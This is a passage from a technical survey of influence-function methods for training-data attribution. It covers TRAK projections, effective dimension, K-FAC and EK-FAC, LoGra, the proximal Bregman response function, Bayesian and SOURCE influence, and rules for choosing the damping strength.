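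The matrix in the middle is a projected version of G without the weight πⱼ(1 − πⱼ) on each example's term. TRAK omits this weight because it made little difference in tests. But an example that the model classifies with probability 0.99 has a weight of only 0.0099 in G, so omitting the weight makes the curvature from that example about a hundred times larger. If all examples had the same probability, this would rescale the scores without changing their order. When probabilities vary, it adds relatively more curvature from examples where the model is confident.

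TRAK regularizes the inverse through its projection rather than through explicit damping. In the two-parameter model, suppose q and g are both (1, 0.1), and we project onto a single number, either the sum or the difference of the two coordinates. The projected curvature is 2 + 0.01 = 2.01 in both cases. The sum gives a score of 1.1²/2.01 = 0.60 and the difference gives 0.9²/2.01 = 0.40, while the exact score is 1.5. The average of the two projected scores is 0.50, which is the dot product of the gradients divided by 2.01. Projecting onto one number therefore removes nearly all the extra weight that the exact inverse gives the flat direction, as strong damping would, and adds random error.

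On image classifiers and BERT, TRAK matched the LDS of datamodels fitted to thousands of retrained networks while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. Park and colleagues justify the projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which random projections approximately preserve dot products between a fixed set of vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that an influence score also contains a matrix inverse, and preserving dot products doesn't ensure that projection preserves the inverse.

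### Effective dimension

A way to compare damping, truncation and projection is to count how many directions each one keeps. For damping, the count is the sum of the filter factors, called the effective dimension:

d(λ) = Σₖ σₖ/(σₖ + λ)

The definition requires a matrix without negative eigenvalues, so the table uses only the toy Hessian's three positive ones.

| λ | Factor at σ = 10 | Factor at σ = 0.1 | Factor at σ = 0.001 | Effective dimension |
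|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 2.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 2.91 |

The count also has a meaning for scores. Let F be the average of ggᵀ over the training examples with their real labels, known as the empirical Fisher matrix. The average damped self-influence is then

(1/N) Σᵢ gᵢᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹gᵢ = trace[(F + λI)⁻¹F] = d(λ)

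If we instead keep k eigenvectors of F, the average self-influence is k. If we project onto m random dimensions without damping, it is m, as long as m is no larger than the rank of F. Projecting onto m dimensions therefore corresponds to damping with the λ at which d(λ) = m. In the two-parameter model with m = 1, this λ is 0.14, and the damped score of 0.53 is close to the average projected score of 0.50. The match is exact only for the average self-influence, so it is a rough guide for other scores.

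A larger projection therefore isn't always better. Suppose m equals N and the projected gradients are linearly independent. TRAK's matrix then gives each training example a nonzero score for itself and zero for all the others. Scores for queries from outside the training set don't follow this pattern, but they lose the regularization too. Hu and colleagues note that the results of Park and colleagues' tests didn't always improve as m grew.

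The effective dimension can be far below the rank and still include contributions from many flat directions. Under the power law that Meterez and colleagues found for G, if one direction in a thousand has curvature above λ, the effective dimension is about eight times the number of such directions. Truncating at λ would discard roughly nine tenths of the effective dimension, even though each discarded direction adds little to it.

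### When a projection preserves the score

For the undamped score, Hu and colleagues prove that a projection must be injective on the range of the curvature matrix, meaning that it never maps two different vectors in the range to the same point. The range consists of all combinations of directions with nonzero curvature. If a projection sends one of the directions in the range to zero, an example whose gradient lies along that direction has a projected self-influence of zero. Its exact self-influence is positive, so no constant factor can correct the error. The projection therefore needs at least as many dimensions as the matrix has nonzero eigenvalues. For the empirical Fisher matrix of a large network, this is typically about the number of training examples.

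Damping relaxes the requirement because errors barely matter along directions whose curvature is far below λ, where λ dominates both before and after projection. For a tolerance ε, an m of order d(λ)/ε² is enough, plus a term for the probability that the random projection fails. Hu and colleagues construct matrices for which a smaller Gaussian projection fails, so no better bound of this kind can hold for every matrix.

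A projection can satisfy the guarantee and still get an individual score badly wrong. The guarantee limits the error of a score to ε times the geometric mean of the two examples' undamped self-influences. With 5,000 training examples and linearly independent gradients, each undamped self-influence is 5,000, so the permitted error for ε = 0.1 is 500. The average damped self-influence is only d(λ), which might be 50.

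A query outside the training set raises another difficulty, which Hu and colleagues call leakage. Suppose the curvature is 2 along one direction and zero along another, the training gradient is (1, 0) and the query gradient is (1, 1). The exact score is 0.5, because the training gradient has no component along the flat direction. Projecting onto the sum of the coordinates gives a score of 2 × 1/2 = 1, and projecting onto their difference gives 0. Both scores are wrong because the projection mixes in the query's component along the flat direction. Hu and colleagues again need a projection as large as the rank to bound this error, even with damping.

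The experiments were more encouraging. They used a logistic regression and a small network on digits, and a ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR-10, each with 5,000 training examples. The normalized error began to fall once m was about as large as the effective dimension d(λ), and leakage fell quickly. Predicting the results of retraining required a larger m, with LDS approaching its best value only when m was 10 to 100 times d(λ). The λ that minimized projection error also did not maximize LDS.

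Hu and colleagues' theory gives conditions under which a projected score is close to the damped score. They leave open whether the damped score is close to the effect of retraining. They acknowledge that their theory allows an analyst to discard low-curvature directions that improved predictions of retraining in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Some models need neither truncation nor projection. In *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, Sun and Valaee (2026) express the parameter shift as a combination of the gradients of the training outputs. They then solve for one unknown per output per training example instead of one per parameter, without approximating the inverse. This takes less computation when the model is large and the dataset small. But for all of CIFAR-10, the matrix of dot products between gradients would have 500,000 rows and columns and take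 up about a terabyte. The method also requires a network that stays close to its linear approximation throughout training. In their tests, a strong penalty on moving away from the initial weights kept a network nearly linear but lowered its accuracy.

### Building K-FAC and EK-FAC

Kronecker-factored methods approximate the curvature matrix itself in a form that takes little compute to invert. Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) in 2015 to speed up training. In 2018, George and colleagues introduced EK-FAC, which corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues and has become a common choice for influence functions in large language models. The construction starts from G and has three steps.

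The first step keeps only the blocks of G that belong to single layers and sets every entry that links two layers to zero, which leaves a small matrix to invert for each layer. In the two-weight network at w₁ = w₂ = 1, all four entries of G are 1, and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Keeping only the diagonal gives the identity matrix, with eigenvalues 1 and 1. This raises the curvature in the flat direction from 0 to 1 and halves it in the sharp direction. For the training example with target 0, the score for its effect on the output doubles from 1 to 2. In a chain of eight such weights, the score would be eight times too large. A uniform error wouldn't affect rankings, but the links between layers usually vary from one direction to another, so the error usually isn't uniform.

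The second step factors each block. Consider a layer that multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix, and let s be the gradient with respect to the result. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is sᵢaⱼ. An entry of the layer's block in G is therefore an average of the form

E[aⱼaₗ sᵢsₖ]

where s comes from labels sampled from the model's predictions. K-FAC treats the inputs as independent of the gradients and replaces this average with E[aⱼaₗ] × E[sᵢsₖ]. The block becomes the Kronecker product of two small matrices, Sᵢₙ for the inputs and Sₒᵤₜ for the gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two factors have a million each. The inverse of the product is the product of the inverses, so the software never has to form the large matrix.

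Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a layer has one input and one output, and that a = s = 2 on half the examples and a = s = 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²s², which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of s² and gets 2 × 2 = 4. If instead s is 0 when a is 2, and 2 when a is 0, the true curvature is 0 and K-FAC still gives 4.

The third step turns K-FAC into EK-FAC. Each K-FAC eigenvector is the Kronecker product of one eigenvector from each factor, and its eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the mean squared component of the sampled gradients along that eigenvector. This fixes both one-weight examples above. For the larger layer, it requires storing a million more numbers.

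### Projecting the factors in LoGra

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, a projection method meant to help credit or compensate the people whose data trained a language model. LoGra uses the same layer structure, projecting a and s separately instead of forming a layer's gradient and then projecting it. Projecting each to 64 dimensions shrinks the million-entry gradient in the example above to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. In tests of counterfactual predictions, LoGra's accuracy was competitive with that of methods that need more computation.

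Separate projections need more dimensions for the same accuracy. Hu and colleagues' bound on the total size grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², where ε is the error, so halving the error takes up to 16 times as many dimensions instead of 4. Without damping, each projection must also be injective on the range of its own factor.

A principal-component projection replaces the random directions with the leading eigenvectors of Sᵢₙ and Sₒᵤₜ. It is a form of truncation, but without a single curvature threshold. Suppose the eigenvalues of Sᵢₙ are 10, 1 and 0.5, those of Sₒᵤₜ are 10, 0.1 and 0.05, and the projection keeps the top two of each. It retains a direction with curvature 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and discards one with curvature 0.5 × 10 = 5. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of components alone which curvatures the scores include.

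### A wrong eigenvalue acts like damping

Suppose an approximation has the right eigenvector but uses the eigenvalue s instead of the true σ. The filter factor along that direction is then σ/s, the same as with damping of s − σ. In the toy Hessian, using 0.021 in place of 0.001 has the same effect on the flattest direction as λ = 0.02. B's score falls from 3.3 to 0.44, although the run's settings would still list λ = 0. An eigenvalue that is too small acts like negative damping, so using 0.05 in place of 0.1 raises A's score from 1.5 to 2. Nobody chooses or logs this damping, which varies by direction.

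EK-FAC corrects the scale of each eigenvector it uses, but not its direction. In the two-parameter example with curvatures of 2 and 0.01, rotating the eigenvectors by ten degrees raises the measured curvature along the flat direction to 0.07, seven times the true value, but lowers it along the sharp direction by only 3%, to 1.94. Curvatures measured along the wrong perpendicular directions always lie between the smallest and largest true eigenvalues. Misaligned eigenvectors therefore tend to suppress the flattest directions, much as damping does.

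An explicit λ much larger than these errors hides them. With λ = 1, for example, it hardly matters whether a curvature is 0.01 or 0.07. Two approximations can therefore give almost the same scores under strong damping but very different ones under weak damping.

### Which approximation costs the most

Hong and colleagues compared H with G as part of a larger experiment that measured how much each step from the exact Hessian to K-FAC worsens attribution. For every setting of their small tanh networks, they drew 100 random halves of the 1,617 training images and trained 50 networks on each half, or about 5,000 retrainings per setting. They did not use damping, because it would have blurred the differences between the matrices. Instead, they used a pseudo-inverse that dropped eigenvalues below 0.0001 in absolute value.

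LDS generally fell with each successive approximation, from the exact Hessian to G, the layer blocks of G, EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. The table shows how much each of these four steps contributed to the overall change in networks with eight layers of 16 units. The first number in each cell is the step's share of the added approximation error, and the second is its share of the lost LDS.

| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
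|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to G | 3.5% / 72% | 2.6% / 19% | 0.04% / 5% |
| G to layer blocks | 6.7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8.3% / 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

At 10 epochs, moving from layer blocks to EK-FAC added almost a third of the error but slightly improved LDS, whereas replacing H with G added little error but lowered LDS substantially. The gaps between methods narrowed as training went on, so a given share of the total LDS loss represents a smaller drop at 1,000 epochs than at 10.

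Part of the mismatch between error and LDS may come from how Hong and colleagues measured error. They multiplied a training gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, and computed the result's distance from the original gradient. Along a shared eigenvector with exact eigenvalue σ and approximate eigenvalue s, this contributes (σ/s − 1)² times the squared gradient component. The factor is 0.81 when the approximate eigenvalue is ten times too large and 81 when it is ten times too small, so the measure mostly reflects underestimated curvature. It also does not include the query gradients, on which LDS depends. A low approximation error is therefore weak evidence that the scores are good.

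Most of the approximations got worse with depth. As networks grew from one layer to eight, more of G lay in the links between layers, and the share of the LDS loss caused by dropping those links rose from 9% to 26%. EK-FAC's eigenvectors also moved further from those of the true blocks, an error that correcting the eigenvalues can't fix. These results are a reason for caution about very deep models, although Hong and colleagues didn't test convolutional networks or transformers.

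For networks with one hidden layer of 32, 64 and 128 units, dropping the links between layers accounted for 47%, 25% and 43% of the LDS change. Moving from layer blocks to EK-FAC added 9%, 39% and 26% of the error. Hong and colleagues report these LDS changes as positive numbers, though they report losses elsewhere as negative. Since they describe the same ordering of methods at every width, these changes are presumably losses too. The results cover only three widths and follow no clear trend, so they don't show how these approximations behave in wider networks.

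The threshold of 0.0001 complicates all these comparisons, and Hong and colleagues never varied it. The same threshold can remove different directions from each of the five matrices. Suppose a direction has a true curvature of 0.00001 and EK-FAC estimates it at 0.001. The exact Hessian's pseudo-inverse drops the direction, while EK-FAC's keeps it with a filter factor of 0.01. Some of the differences in LDS may therefore come from truncation rather than approximation quality. Hong and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with thresholds from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² and with damping instead of truncation. Until someone does, the ranking of the methods is better supported than the exact contribution of each step.

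## What a regularized score estimates

Damping, early stopping, truncation and approximate curvature all move an influence score away from the value that the exact inverse Hessian would give. Bae, Ng and colleagues attribute most of this difference to a change in what the score estimates, rather than to error. They argue that a damped score computed from the Gauss-Newton matrix G is a poor estimate of the effect of retraining but a good first-order estimate of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF describes how the parameters respond to removing an example when penalties keep the model's outputs and weights near their trained values.

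### The argument for the PBRF

The argument has five premises:

1. An influence score is a derivative at the trained parameters θ̂, so it describes a move away from θ̂ and not the outcome of a new run.
2. Adding λI to the curvature matrix has the same effect as adding the penalty ½λ‖θ − θ̂‖² to the loss.
3. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so the derivation needs another objective, one that θ̂ does minimize.
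4. The damped score from G is the first derivative of the response under such an objective.
5. The first-order approximation and the solver add little further error.

Only the last premise is empirical. The objective in the third and fourth is the PBRF's. Let uᵢ(θ) be the network's outputs on training example i, and ℓᵢ the loss as a function of those outputs. After the removal of z, the PBRF is the θ that minimizes

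(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θ̂‖²

where Dᵢ(θ) = ℓᵢ(uᵢ(θ)) − ℓᵢ(uᵢ(θ̂)) − ∇ℓᵢ(uᵢ(θ̂))ᵀ(uᵢ(θ) − uᵢ(θ̂))

The first term penalizes changes to the model's predictions on the training set. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss and its tangent at the trained outputs. If the loss is convex in the outputs, Dᵢ is never negative and equals zero at θ̂. For squared error, Dᵢ is half the squared distance between the new and old outputs. For both squared error and cross-entropy, minimizing Dᵢ is equivalent to training on the model's own predictions instead of the labels.

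The second term represents deleting z, since it lowers the objective as the loss on z rises. The third is the damping penalty. Without the second term, θ̂ minimizes the objective even if training stopped early.

This objective also explains why G appears in the score. The slope of each Dᵢ with respect to the outputs is zero at θ̂. The residual R, which can make a Hessian indefinite, is weighted by those slopes, so it vanishes and the curvature of the first term is exactly G. Differentiating the stationarity condition then gives a parameter change of (1/N)(G + λI)⁻¹g. For an example like C in the toy Hessian, whose gradient lies along a direction of negative curvature, the PBRF still gives a positive score, because every eigenvalue of G + λI is positive.

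### Five sources of disagreement with retraining

The one-parameter model with training values 1, 2, 3 and 6 shows how a damped score differs from the result of retraining. Suppose training stopped early at θ = 4 instead of reaching the mean of 3, and we remove the 6. In each row of the table, we make one more change to the calculation.

| Calculation | Final θ | Shift from the row above |
|---|---|---|
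| Retrain from scratch without the 6 | 2 | |
| Start from θ = 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the penalty, with λ = 1 | 3.14 | 1.14 |
| Replace the training loss with the divergences | 3.71 | 0.57 |
| Linearize | 3.75 | 0.04 |
| Stop a Neumann series after three steps of size 0.25 | 3.78 | 0.03 |

The starting point makes no difference here because the loss has a single minimum. The divergences matter because half of the move from 4 to 2 is unrelated to the 6. Further training on all four examples would have reached 3.

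Bae, Ng and colleagues call the five shifts the warm-start gap, the proximity gap, the non-convergence gap, the linearization error and the solver error. They use "gap" for the first three because each is the difference between correct answers to different questions.

To measure them, they trained a base model and deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. For each deletion, they ran every version of the calculation and computed the average distance between the outputs of successive versions on the training set. The table shows some of their results. Sizes can be compared only within a row, because the models' outputs have different scales.

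| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, Concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
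| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The gaps are much larger than the errors in most rows. The margin is smallest for the transformer, whose linearization error is about a sixth of its smallest gap. The sum of a row is only an upper limit on the total disagreement, because shifts in different directions can partly cancel.

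Errors that are small relative to large gaps don't prove that the scores are accurate, because deleting one example among thousands has only a tiny effect. In the one-parameter model, the linearization error of 0.04 is small compared with the proximity gap of 1.14, but it is an eighth of the PBRF's move of 0.29. Correlations across the deleted examples are a better test. The next table compares the scores with the change in test loss under three targets for five networks trained on MNIST.

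| Target and type of correlation | Fully connected | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch, Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Retraining from scratch, rank | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Retraining from θ̂, Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Retraining from θ̂, rank | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| PBRF, Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
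| PBRF, rank | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, two unrelated quantities typically have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, so the values for retraining from scratch are mostly indistinguishable from noise. The match with the PBRF is far too strong to be chance, but it is less complete than the Pearson correlations suggest. For LeNet, a few examples with large effects probably produce the 0.93 correlation, while the order of the rest is much harder to predict.

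The evidence that damped scores fail to predict retraining is also limited to deletions of single examples with one random seed, where noise easily hides the effect. Wang and colleagues found that their damped scores did predict the effect of removing random halves of the data, averaged over many seeds. The PBRF argument doesn't explain why.

### When λ is part of the question

If the penalty is part of what the score is meant to estimate, changing λ changes the quantity being estimated, so two scores can disagree without either being wrong. In the toy Hessian, B outranks A at λ = 0.001, where the model can move far from its trained weights, and A outranks B at λ = 0.02, where it has to stay close. Someone who asks only which example mattered more hasn't specified how far the model may move, and the PBRF provides no basis for preferring either value. Bae, Ng and colleagues used λ = 0.001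 for every model except the transformer, for which they used 0.01.

Agreement with the PBRF can't settle the choice, because more damping improves the agreement almost automatically. Raising λ on an MNIST network reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap. In the one-parameter model, now trained to its minimum at 3, the influence estimate is 75% of the PBRF's move without damping and 97.5% at λ = 9. But at λ = 9 the PBRF moves only 0.08, compared with a true move of 1. With a large enough λ, any influence score closely matches the PBRF's move, but that move is close to zero.

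The λ set in a program may also differ from the effective λ in the score it computes. For the fully connected networks, λ was set to 0.001, and LiSSA ran for 5,000 steps with a step size of at most 0.1. The formula for a stopped Neumann series implies that such a run recovers at most 39% of the damped inverse in the flattest directions, as if λ were at least 0.0025. This shortfall could easily go undetected in the measured solver error, because movement along flat directions barely changes the outputs on the training set.

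Even with λ fixed, the question depends on how the network represents its function, as the two-weight network showed. This comes from the penalty on distance between weights, since the divergences depend only on outputs.

The main objection is that people who use attribution usually want to know about retraining. An author who asks whether a model would have produced a passage without her book is asking about a model that never saw it. She has little interest in what would happen if a penalty held the model near weights that the book had helped to shape. Wei and colleagues add that the Bregman objective is non-standard and "tailored specifically to be closer to influence functions". On this view, a close match shows that influence functions compute what they were derived to compute, but not that the result is useful.

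Defenders of the PBRF can reply that it is at least well defined. For one trained model and a stated λ, it describes a specific local change, whereas retraining gives a different answer for every seed. Developers can check a solver against it without mistaking the difference between the PBRF and retraining for solver error. It also has uses that don't depend on retraining, such as finding mislabelled data. On MNIST images with a tenth of the labels randomized, inspecting the 20% of examples with the highest PBRF self-influence found more than 80% of the mislabelled ones. This reading is still current, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the PBRF its own section.

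The reply makes a good case for testing algorithms against the PBRF, but it doesn't address the author's complaint, because the PBRF can be well defined without answering the question she asked.

### A limit on further training

Wei and colleagues choose a target that needs no special objective. They consider someone who has the training data and the final weights, perhaps downloaded from a public repository, but neither the training algorithm nor any checkpoints. That person can't reconstruct how much an example contributed to training. What they can measure is how sensitive the finished model is to it, by training further with and without the example:

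sensitivity to z = E[f after further training without z − f after further training on all the data]

E averages over random orders of the data. Subtracting the second run removes the effect of extra training, which the PBRF removes with its divergences. Bae, Ng and colleagues had tried a similar subtraction for single runs. On four datasets, the results had Pearson correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with influence scores, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for plain retraining from θ̂ and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF.

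Under this reading, λ limits how far further training can move the parameters. Negative eigenvalues of H set a minimum for λ, and above that minimum the choice depends on how much further training the analyst has in mind. Wei and colleagues leave that amount open, noting that too little training may produce no measurable effect, while the results of too much no longer describe the model in question.

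The early-stopping rule λ ≈ 1/(αJ) would tie λ to a specific amount of training if the analyst stated the learning rate α and the number of steps J. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, further training ran for ten epochs of about 96 steps at a learning rate of 0.04. For plain gradient steps, the rule gives λ ≈ 0.26 after the first epoch and λ ≈ 0.026 after the tenth. The experimenters used λ = 0.01 throughout for the influence scores from iterative solvers, so they compared the same scores with training lengths that correspond to different values of λ.

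This may help explain why gradient dot products, the limit of very large λ, did best early in further training, but not why influence scores never matched that peak. Success on this target also doesn't carry over to retraining from scratch. On two small regression datasets, scores from all the gradient-based methods were nearly uncorrelated with the results of retraining from scratch.

### The localization strength of a posterior

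*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* replaces the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters near it. The density at θ is proportional to

exp(−κR(θ) − ½γ‖θ − θ̂‖²)

where R is the average training loss, κ acts as an effective number of examples, and γ, the localization strength, holds the distribution near θ̂. The influence of z is the change in the average of f when z gets slightly less weight. A standard identity from statistical physics turns this derivative into a covariance:

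influence of removing z ∝ Cov(L(z, θ), f(θ))

Two examples therefore influence each other if their losses rise and fall together as the parameters vary. Measuring this doesn't require inverting the Hessian. If the loss is quadratic near θ̂, the parameters have covariance (κH + γI)⁻¹, and the loss covariance is the damped influence score with λ = γ/κ, up to a constant factor. When the loss isn't quadratic, the loss covariance also includes higher-order effects that an influence function ignores.

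The method estimates the covariance by sampling. Starting from θ̂, it repeatedly takes a small gradient step on the loss and the penalty, adds random noise, and records the loss on every training and query example. The CIFAR-10 experiment used four such chains of 100 steps each. The method's advantage is greatest for large models, because it avoids the heavy computation of fitting the curvature. For 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia language models tested.

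The Bayesian scores had mixed results in retraining tests. On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, they matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, doing slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. EK-FAC was about five times faster there, and the LDS of both methods varied substantially between seeds. On Pythia-14M fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the Bayesian scores' best LDS in a wide search over settings was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain gradient dot products.

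These numbers aren't comparable with LDS values from other studies. According to the paper's formula, each correlation is computed across queries for one retrained model, while the usual LDS is computed across retrained models for one query. A method could therefore get a higher LDS by predicting which queries are hard, regardless of the training subset. The retrained CIFAR-10 models were also trained for one epoch, while the model used to compute the scores was trained for eight.

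The Bayesian reading does not fix λ, but replaces it with the ratio of two settings, γ/κ. According to the paper, γ and the temperature inside κ are part of the definition of the distribution, and there is no known rigorous way to choose them. With the published settings, γ/κ was 50 for the ResNet-9 and 62.5 for Pythia-14M, while the EK-FAC runs on CIFAR-10 used a damping of 10⁻⁸. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar despite these very different nominal values, which suggests that the test is insensitive to λ or that γ/κ corresponds only loosely to damping in real networks. In a sweep on CIFAR-10, LDS stayed stable for γ/κ from about 0.3 to 1,000, provided that the first 100 steps of each chain were discarded and the loss settled, but all of those values may be strong damping.

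The sampler also requires a step size, a chain length, a number of chains, and a number of early steps to discard. A short chain also regularizes the estimate, although these settings ought to affect only its accuracy. After t steps of size s on a quadratic loss, the variance along an eigenvector is about (1 − e^(−stp))/p, where p = κσ + γ, which has the same form as a stopped Neumann series. In the speed comparison, the chains ran for 500 steps with no early steps discarded. Under the plain update rule, they would have reached only about half of their final variance along flat directions.

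For a query image of a lemon, training images of oranges were helpful according to the Bayesian scores but harmful according to EK-FAC. The paper conjectures that both are right. Oranges may help a model recognize fruit in general but make it worse at telling one fruit from another, and the settings would then determine which effect the score measures.

### The length of the training run

SOURCE, the method of Bae, Lin and colleagues, ties λ to a quantity that an analyst can look up. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of a training example z through the optimizer's steps. If z appears at step k, reducing its weight changes the parameters by a multiple of z's gradient. Each later step with learning rate η multiplies that change by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian at that step. Adding up the contributions from every appearance of z gives its effect on the final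 parameters, whether or not training converged.

Exact unrolling has to store the parameters at every step, and the largest model on which anyone had used it had 300,000 parameters. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, the contribution along an eigenvector with curvature σ is the gradient component times

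(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

This is again the filter of a stopped Neumann series, which is close to that of a damped inverse with λ = 1/(ηK). With a single segment, SOURCE is therefore roughly an ordinary damped influence function in which the training schedule determines λ. Bae, Lin and colleagues point out that an analyst would otherwise have to tune λ by hand.

In the toy Hessian, a run with ηK = 100 gives A a score of 1.50 and B a score of 0.59. A run ten times as long leaves A's score at 1.50 and raises B's to 2.20. The ranking still depends on λ, but the reversal now describes a difference between the two models. Longer training lets the parameters move further along the flat direction where B has its effect, so B has more influence on the model that trained for longer.

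With several segments, SOURCE also accounts for forgetting. Along a direction with curvature σ, a later segment multiplies any earlier change by e^(−ηKσ). If ηK = 50 for that segment, 95% of the change survives when σ = 0.001, but less than 1% survives when σ = 0.1. The same factor lets SOURCE score examples from an early stage of training, such as pretraining data, after a later stage on other data. An ordinary influence function cannot separate the stages.

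Bae, Lin and colleagues report that SOURCE predicts the effects of retraining better than earlier methods in tests on networks with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. They found the largest advantage for models that had not converged or had trained in stages. SOURCE's counterfactual is also closer to what most users have in mind, because it removes the example from the whole training run, not only from the neighbourhood of θ̂.

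SOURCE requires the learning rates, the number of steps and several checkpoints (six in the paper's experiments). The work of computing scores grows roughly in proportion to the number of checkpoints. The analyst must still make some choices, such as where to divide the training run, and the formula treats gradients and curvature at different steps as statistically independent. SOURCE also takes its eigenvalues from EK-FAC, so an overestimated eigenvalue still acts as extra damping that the schedule doesn't justify.

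## Choosing the strength of regularization

SOURCE derives λ from the training schedule, but an analyst without the learning rates and checkpoints must choose it another way. Many people use a software default or a value from an earlier paper. Inverse-problems theory has well-tested rules for choosing λ, but they require information about the errors that is rarely available in attribution. Trying many values and comparing each with retraining works, but it requires hundreds of training runs.

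### Three standard rules

Suppose y is a set of noisy measurements of Kx, where K is a known matrix and x is unknown, and let x_λ be the damped estimate of x. The discrepancy principle picks the largest λ for which

‖Kx_λ − y‖ ≤ τη

where η is the size of the error in y and τ is a constant slightly above 1. The left side is the residual, the mismatch between the estimate and the measurements. An estimate that fits the measurements more closely than their own error is fitting noise. The rule needs a good value for η, and if that value is too low, λ comes out too small.

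The L-curve method chooses λ without needing η. The analyst computes x_λ for many values of λ and plots its length against the residual on logarithmic axes. Lowering λ when it is already small makes x_λ much longer for little gain in fit, while raising λ when it is already large makes the fit much worse for little reduction in length. The method picks the λ at the corner between these two regions, so it works only if the plot has a corner.

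Generalized cross-validation estimates how well x_λ would predict a measurement left out of the fit. It minimizes

‖Kx_λ − y‖² / (m − d(λ))²

where m is the number of measurements and d(λ) is the effective dimension. The denominator penalizes estimates that use many directions, since the residual alone would always favour λ = 0. The rule needs errors that are random, uncorrelated and equal in variance.

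Melnyk and Neumayer classify the discrepancy principle as an a posteriori rule because it uses both the measurements and their error level. They classify the L-curve and generalized cross-validation as heuristic rules, which use only the measurements.

### What a small residual proves

In attribution, H takes the place of K and a gradient takes the place of y. The gradient is exact up to rounding, so η is close to zero and the discrepancy principle leads to almost no damping. The important errors come from the curvature matrix, the quadratic approximation and the random seed, and the residual does not measure any of them.

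The L-curve probably has no useful corner. According to the earlier Fisher calculation and the power law for G, each tenfold range of curvature contains about the same share of a training gradient's squared length. Every tenfold cut in λ therefore makes the solution roughly ten times longer and reduces the residual slightly, until λ reaches the bottom of the spectrum.

Cross-validation fails for another reason. Predicting a missing entry of a gradient is unrelated to predicting what happens when training data are missing. For attribution, the held-out measurement would have to be a model retrained on a new subset, so cross-validation becomes an LDS test and requires just as much retraining.

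An iterative solver's residual, (H + λI)x − q, reaches zero when the solver converges at the chosen λ. In the toy Hessian, B's score is 3.03 at λ = 0.0001 and 0.41 at λ = 0.02, but a converged solver has zero residual at both values. Only retraining could show which score is the better prediction.

A nearly solved system can also give an inaccurate score. In the two-parameter model with curvatures 2 and 0.01 and gradients (1, 0.1), a solution that omits the flat direction leaves a residual only 10% as long as the gradient but loses two thirds of the score.

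Hong and colleagues also used a residual as their error measure, and lower values generally went with a higher LDS. But they were comparing curvature matrices at a fixed truncation threshold. An analyst who used the same measure to choose the damping for an exact, invertible Hessian would always choose λ = 0.

### The Bakushinskii veto

A theorem by Bakushinskii limits what any heuristic rule can guarantee. In the version given by *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskii veto* (2010), a convergent method that chooses λ from the measurements alone exists if and only if the inverse is continuous. A method is convergent if its estimate approaches the true solution as the measurement error shrinks to zero, whatever form the error takes.

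To prove this, suppose such a rule exists. It must return the exact solution for error-free measurements, because zero error is one of the cases it has to handle. Now take a sequence of error-free measurements y₁, y₂, … of different unknowns that approaches another error-free measurement y. The rule returns the exact solution for each yₙ. But each yₙ could also be a noisy measurement of the unknown behind y, and the rule receives the same input either way, so its solutions must approach the exact solution for y. The exact solutions therefore approach the solution for y whenever the measurements approach y, which means that the problem was already stable.

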